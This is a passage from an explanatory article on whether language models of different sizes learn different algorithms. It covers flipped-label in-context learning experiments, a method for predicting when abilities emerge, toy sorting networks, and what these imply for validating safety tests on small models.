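where $S$ is the strength of the signal and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. With 16 examples and both quantities equal to 1, going from 2 directions to 10 raises the error from about 0.31 to 1.31. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so the larger model is worse than useless here. When the extra directions do carry signal, however, they can make the larger model better.

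The other simplified model has two layers and several attention heads, and must decide whether two hidden features match. Under certain conditions, the best small network's units are a subset of the best large network's. In one case there are eight features, two of them important. The large network has eight heads and the small one has four, and the small one lets in half as much noise. On this theory, the models behave differently because the large one covers more features, though both process them the same way. How a model responds to its prompt therefore changes with size, but calling this a new algorithm would overstate the difference.

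The theory fits random label errors better than it fits a complete reversal. In the regression model, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction at every size. In the other model, at both sizes, the heads come in opposite pairs whose outputs stay the same when every label is reversed. Neither model includes prior associations between labels and meanings, so neither can represent a conflict between those meanings and the examples. The theory may explain why larger models are more easily distracted, but it leaves the most striking result, accuracy far below chance, largely unexplained.

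Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on five tasks, with 16 examples per prompt. Larger models again lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to an example, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model attended mainly to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both. The theory predicts this difference, although attention is only indirect evidence of what a model uses.

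*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models that could do a task with ordinary labels usually did significantly worse when the labels in the examples were flipped. A drop in accuracy shows that the examples influenced the model, but only a score below chance shows that they outweighed the meaning of the labels.

All these tests used models released by 2023, so they don't show how the models of 2025 and 2026 respond to flipped labels. The Flan-PaLM result is a good reason not to extrapolate from size alone, since developers now train their models extensively after pretraining.

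### Predicting a jump from smaller models

It may be possible to predict when an ability will appear without knowing which algorithm a larger model will learn. Snell and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, or further training, existing models on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a weaker stage of pretraining than a model that is only given a few examples in its prompt.

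They describe a model by its pretraining loss $L$ instead of its size, and performance on a task by

$$\text{performance} = A \max(E - L,\, 0) + B.$$

$B$ is the level of guessing and $A$ is the rate of improvement after the ability appears. The model starts to improve on the task once its loss falls below $E$, the point of emergence. Fine-tuning on $D$ examples moves this point according to

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

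where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. Suppose the point of emergence is at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and 2.1 after 1,000. If $\alpha$ is 1, each tenfold cut in examples lowers it by 0.1. Extending the line to the five examples in a prompt gives about 1.87, which is the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an openly available family. They fitted the curve to saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which were at chance without fine-tuning, and checked it against versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Using all the saved versions of the small model, they predicted the point of emergence to within 0.1 units of loss on all four tasks. They then left out the later versions to see how early a prediction could succeed:

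| Task | How far ahead the method worked, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These are the earliest successes, and on GSM8K a prediction from an intermediate set of versions narrowly failed, so the method isn't perfectly consistent. The researchers also applied it to APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion, but they had no Llama 2 model that large to test the prediction.

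The results are evidence that small models can often learn more than their failures on prompts suggest. They do not show that a small model solves the task the same way a larger model does. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. Small and large models may well share a solution if the ability was already there, but if fine-tuning creates it, the small model could learn a shortcut specific to the fine-tuning examples. To help decide between these possibilities, researchers could use diagnostic inputs to compare a fine-tuned small model with a larger model that needs only a prompt.

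### From toy tasks to large models

The clearest evidence that size can change which algorithm a network learns comes from tiny networks trained on artificial tasks. One such case is enough to refute the claim that models from the same family always learn the same solution. Applying the result to a particular pair of language models requires further assumptions, some of them doubtful.

The toy networks usually learn one task, whereas a language model learns many at once. Broad training can create competition that a toy task leaves out, as in the work of Huang and colleagues. It can also supply useful features; for example, learning multiplication helped small models add. Pretraining on text also shifted Pythia models towards a different way of tracking permutations. An effect of size found in narrow training may therefore even be reversed in a language model.

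Researchers can also list the plausible solutions to a toy task in advance, but not to a task like summarizing a report or fixing a program. The flipped-label test does not need such a list because it defines its rules in terms of behaviour. But many procedures could lead a model to follow the examples it is given, so the test can detect a change in the function a model computes without identifying the algorithm that computes it.

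The proposed explanation of the sorting result depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity, so it could also apply to models far larger than a network 32 dimensions wide. A language model with billions of parameters has ample capacity to sort sixteen numbers, but it may still have too little for rare or difficult tasks. Huang and colleagues found such limits in models with hundreds of millions of parameters. However, the switch at a width of about 60 can't be used to predict where, or whether, a language model would switch.

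The small number of seeds is a more serious problem. Toy experiments can use a hundred runs per size, while developers typically release one large model of each size. If two such models use different algorithms, the cause could be the seed rather than the size. Resetting the last layer, as Zhao and colleagues did, gives many runs with little compute, but all of them inherit what the original pretraining run learned. This method therefore shows how much the last stage of learning varies, and probably understates the variation between complete training runs.

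Toy experiments are therefore more useful for showing what can happen, and for developing methods to detect it, than for predicting how often it happens in large models.

### Small models as stand-ins in safety research

A test or explanation that safety researchers have validated on a small model carries over to a large one only if the two models share the relevant part of the solution. For example, a developer might test whether wrong examples in a prompt can mislead a model. The examples might seem nearly harmless on a small pretrained model like those in the flipped-label experiments, but a larger model from the same family could follow them most of the time.

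Small and large models can have equal benchmark scores and still use different algorithms. The narrow and wide sorting networks both score perfectly on ordinary lists, but a tool for monitoring the second attention layer would be useful in only one of them.

It is usually simple to repeat a behavioural test on the large model, using inputs on which the candidate rules disagree. Explanations of a model's internals take more work to check. Researchers can test whether the intermediate result they found in the small model also exists in the large one, and whether removing it has the same effect. Neither kind of check is possible for models that don't exist yet, so forecasts about them are the most difficult. The method of Snell and colleagues can help predict when such a model will pass a test, but not whether a safeguard designed around a smaller model's solution will still work.
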